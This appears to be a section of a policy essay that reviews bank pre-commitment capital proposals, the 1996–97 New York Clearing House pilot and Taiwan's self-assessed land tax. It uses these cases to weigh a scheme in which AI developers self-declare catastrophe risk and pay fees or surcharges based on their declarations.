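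Marshall and Venkataraman (1997), in *Bank Capital Standards for Market Risk*, were more optimistic. In their model, a bank takes either the least risk it can or the most, and the regulator's first task is to move it to the least. Under most reasonable assumptions, pre-commitment does this at a lower cost to society than an ordinary capital requirement. The best fine is under 5% of the excess loss if the bank has a high franchise value (relationships and reputation that it would lose if it failed). If the franchise value is low, the fine can exceed 30%, but banks would still prefer it to the alternative, which could be a capital requirement above 80%.

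The fines can be this small because a bank with a lot to lose from failure already tends to be careful. The model also assumes that the regulator can observe each bank's franchise value and the quality of its loans, and tailor the fine to them. Prescott (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital*, drops the assumption of full information and finds that the proposed schedules are inefficient and might need high fines. Kupiec and O'Brien (1998), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, similarly conclude that the best policy for bank regulation in general depends on facts about each bank that are costly for a regulator to learn.

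### Riskier banks with smaller commitments

Even among healthy banks, a uniform fine may lead a riskier bank to commit less capital than a safer one. Kobayakawa showed that a bank with more variable results won't always commit more capital. Suppose the fine leads each bank to commit capital equal to the loss it has a 1% chance of exceeding. A bank with a 2% chance of losing $100 million commits $100 million. A bank with a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion commits nothing, although its expected loss is two and a half times as large.

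A fine ten times higher would correct the error for that pair, because the second bank would commit the full $1 billion. But it would create the same error with other banks. A bank with a 10% chance of losing $500 million commits $500 million under either fine. A safer bank with a 0.5% chance of losing $600 million commits nothing under the lower fine and $600 million under the higher one. The regulator can't know which fine to use unless it already knows roughly what the banks' risks are.

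Kobayakawa suggested a menu in which each level of capital has its own penalty rate, so that a bank's choice reveals its type. In some cases this separates the banks correctly where a single fine does not, but in others it does no better. The regulator would also have to gather extensive information about the banks' risks before writing the menu. A schedule that makes truthful reporting of a probability the developer's best choice avoids that requirement, because the developer reports one number about a yes-or-no event, whereas a bank's single figure has to summarize a whole distribution of losses.

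### Owners, managers and traders

Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, objected that a bank's owners pay the fine after a breach, while managers and traders choose its positions from day to day. The owners of a large bank are thousands of small shareholders. Managers can lose their bonuses or their jobs, but their salaries can't go below zero, and most who lose their jobs find others.

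In Daripa and Varotto's model, the fine still influences managers who care only about money, because the owners can write contracts that make them behave as the owners wish. But some managers also want to become stars by making spectacular trading profits, and the owners can restrain them only by giving up some profit themselves. The owners therefore choose looser control than the regulator would like, and the bank has a real chance of losing far more than it committed.

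Daripa and Varotto contrast this with a "hard link", such as the internal-models approach, where a formula sets the capital for each level of measured risk whatever the managers want. Parkinson (1998), a senior official at the Federal Reserve Board, found this implausible in *Commentary*. He pointed to Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 after hidden bets on Japanese share prices. Senior managers and regulators didn't know about the bets, so no formula would have counted them. The example doesn't quite answer Daripa and Varotto, who had set fraud aside, but a formula restrains managers only as far as it measures the risks they take.

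The proposed remedy was a probation system in which a bank would choose its own commitment until it suffered a breach, then spend several periods under a rigid formula before it could choose again. This would give a trader who loves risk a reason to hold back, since a large loss would bring years of tight limits. Neither the bank nor the trader would have to pay a fine, but the threat would do little to deter a trader who expects to leave soon.

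### The New York pilot

Ten banks tested the approach in a pilot organised by the New York Clearing House, an association of large banks. The participants were BankAmerica, Bankers Trust, Chase Manhattan, Citicorp, First Chicago NBD, First Union, Fuji Bank, J.P. Morgan, NationsBank and Swiss Bank Corporation. *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998), written by the association's president, describes the results. Before each of the four quarters from October 1996 to September 1997, each bank told its regulator how much capital it was committing, and afterwards it reported its trading profit or loss.

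All forty results were profits, so no bank lost more than it had committed. The smallest profit was 42% of that bank's commitment, and in 26 results the profit exceeded the commitment. Parkinson observed that a bank that committed nothing would also have passed.

How the banks measured their results helps explain this. They counted customer fees, the margin between buying and selling prices, and interest on trading positions, along with gains and losses from their own bets. The steady income could hide losses on those bets in a bad quarter. Markets were also fairly calm during the pilot. They became unsettled in October 1997, a month after it ended, but the banks said this gave them no reason to change their methods.

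Forty results would have been weak evidence even in rougher markets. If each commitment had a 1% chance of being exceeded, forty independent results would show no breach 67% of the time. If the banks had been careless and the chance was 5%, there would still be no breach 13% of the time. The results also weren't independent, because all ten banks were trading in the same markets at the same time.

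It is harder to judge how seriously the banks took their declarations. After the first quarter, Considine told American Banker's *In Focus* that the banks had been conservative because they didn't want their peers or regulators to learn that they had used up their capital. Each bank started from statistical models, asked experienced traders whether the predictions made sense, and took the result to its chairman. Yet the final report says that the commitments were generally well below what the internal-models approach would have required. The banks concluded that multiplying a model's estimate by three was excessive. They may have been right, but they also wanted pre-commitment to replace the internal-models rule, so they had a motive to show that they could manage with less capital.

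The pilot couldn't settle this, because no bank faced a fine. The banks assumed that the only penalty would be disclosure of a breach, and during the pilot even the other participants saw results labeled by number, not name. The banks were also reporting to officials whose support they wanted and who could see every figure.

The banks' profits varied widely relative to their commitments. Bank 9's profits were five to seven times its commitment each quarter, while bank 4's were always smaller than its commitment. Considine attributes such gaps to differences in the kind of trading, appetite for risk and views of what regulatory capital is for. Some of the gap must come from profitability alone, since a bank with many customers earns more on the same risk. But if banks disagreed about what the capital was for, their commitments measured different things. An AI regulator would have the same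 problem if developers interpreted "catastrophe" differently.

### Why regulators kept the internal models

The Clearing House called pre-commitment a viable alternative and asked regulators to help refine it. Regulators did not adopt it, and from 1998 large American trading banks held capital under the internal-models rule. In October 1998, Parkinson wrote that the Federal Reserve was still studying pre-commitment but the Basle Committee was not actively considering it. Any change needed the committee's approval, and most of its members seemed to think the internal models would work well enough.

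Parkinson gave two main reasons for caution. The right penalty depended on each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities, which regulators could not measure. Weak banks might also ignore a penalty that fell due only after they had failed. By then Kupiec and O'Brien, who invented the approach, accepted both points, so they no longer claimed that a simple fine would reliably produce the capital regulators wanted.

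The banks and regulators had also never agreed on a penalty. The banks thought publicity was penalty enough and objected to adding pre-commitment on top of existing rules. Regulators must have seen this as a request to hold less capital with bad publicity as the only penalty.

Parkinson would have combined the two systems. A bank could commit less than three times its model's estimate, but not less than some lower floor. If its losses exceeded the commitment, it would return to the internal-models rule for an extended period, with a multiplier above three. This penalty resembles Daripa and Varotto's probation. The floor would have made the banks' declarations less informative, since every bank that wanted to go below it would commit the same amount, but it would have protected the regulator if the incentives failed.

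### Taiwan's self-assessed land

In Taiwan, the government could force a sale if landowners under-reported the value of their land, but Chang found that most rationally did so anyway. This suggests that the tax rate was higher than the chance of a forced sale.

The identity of the buyer could make matters worse. Harberger's private bidders look for underpriced land, so a low declaration makes a sale more likely. A government that buys land for roads and schools chooses plots mainly by location. If the chance of purchase, q, doesn't depend on the declared value, an owner who values her land at v and declares x can expect to gain

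q·(x − v) − t·x = (q − t)·x − q·v,

where t is the yearly tax rate. This is a straight line in x. If the tax rate exceeds the chance of purchase, she declares the lowest value the law allows, and if it is lower, she declares the highest. At no setting is the true value her one best answer.

Suppose the tax is 2% a year, the chance of purchase is 1% a year, and the land is worth $100,000. Declaring $60,000 saves the owner $800 in tax but costs her $400 on average, since she has a 1% chance of selling for $40,000 too little. To remove her incentive to under-report, the government would have to buy one plot in fifty every year. Few governments would want to buy that much land or anger that many owners. The government could instead target the most underpriced plots, but officials have less reason than private bidders to look for them because they don't keep the profit.

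The penalty also couldn't exceed the value of the land, even for an owner who declared next to nothing, so the government couldn't raise it to make up for rarely buying land. An AI regulator can make up for rare enforcement by setting a surcharge many times larger than the fee saved, but only if the developer can pay it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The two schemes differ from the AI proposal mainly in how often anyone can check a declaration:

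| | Bank pilot | Taiwanese land | AI running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an outcome arrives | Every quarter | When the state buys | About once in a hundred years, at 1% a year |
| Who can test the declaration | The regulator, from the bank's results | The government, by buying | Nobody before harm occurs, then a court |
| Penalty for a low declaration | Disclosure of a breach | At most the value of the land | $46.1 billion after declaring 1% |
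| Whether it took effect | No breach occurred | Too weak a threat to deter most owners | Untried |

The pilot produced forty results in one year. Five AI developers making yearly declarations would need eight years to produce as many, and each result would contain less information. A bank's quarterly profit or loss gives some idea of how risky its trading is, even when the bank stays within its commitment. A year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the risk was 1% or 0.1%. The chance of no catastrophe in those eight years would be 67% if all five developers had an annual risk of 1%, and 96% if they all had an annual risk of 0.1%. A regulator that initially considered the two figures equally likely would end the eight years only slightly favoring the lower one.

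A bank nearing its declared limit can usually sell its positions, so its declaration is partly a promise about how it will behave. An AI developer can likewise withdraw a model after a warning if it serves the model from its own computers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to copy.

The cases also differ in the size of the penalty. Banks in the pilot risked some embarrassment, and a Taiwanese owner risked one piece of land. The surcharge in the running example is about a third of what OpenAI has reported on its balance sheet. Neither case shows whether a company would take the threat of such a large surcharge seriously, or whether a government would collect it.

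Taiwan supports the prediction that people understate when a high declaration costs more than a low one risks. It is better evidence than a classroom experiment because it covers a large population with its own money at stake over more than twenty years. But the penalty was too weak, which leaves untested the other half of the theory, that owners would tell the truth under a balanced regime. The pilot didn't test this either, because it had no fine and no losses.

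The worry about companies that can't pay remains a prediction too, because all ten banks in the pilot were large and profitable. The argument about weak banks comes from models and common sense. The pilot was also too short to reveal a ratchet effect, in which banks distort their declarations because regulators will use them to set next year's requirements. It offers a little support for the concern that declarations from different companies are hard to compare, though profitability explains an unknown part of the differences between the banks' declarations.

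Pre-commitment would be easier to apply to frequent, smaller AI failures than to catastrophes. A developer could declare the largest number of serious security incidents it expected its systems to cause in the next quarter, and pay a fee that rose with that number. If its systems caused more, it could lose the right to assess itself for two years and have to accept limits set by an outside assessor, as Daripa and Varotto proposed for banks. That penalty would affect a company with few assets as much as a rich one, and the regulator could check the results every quarter. Concealment would be a bigger problem than with banks, because trading losses eventually show up in a bank's accounts, whereas an AI incident may appear only in the developer's own logs.
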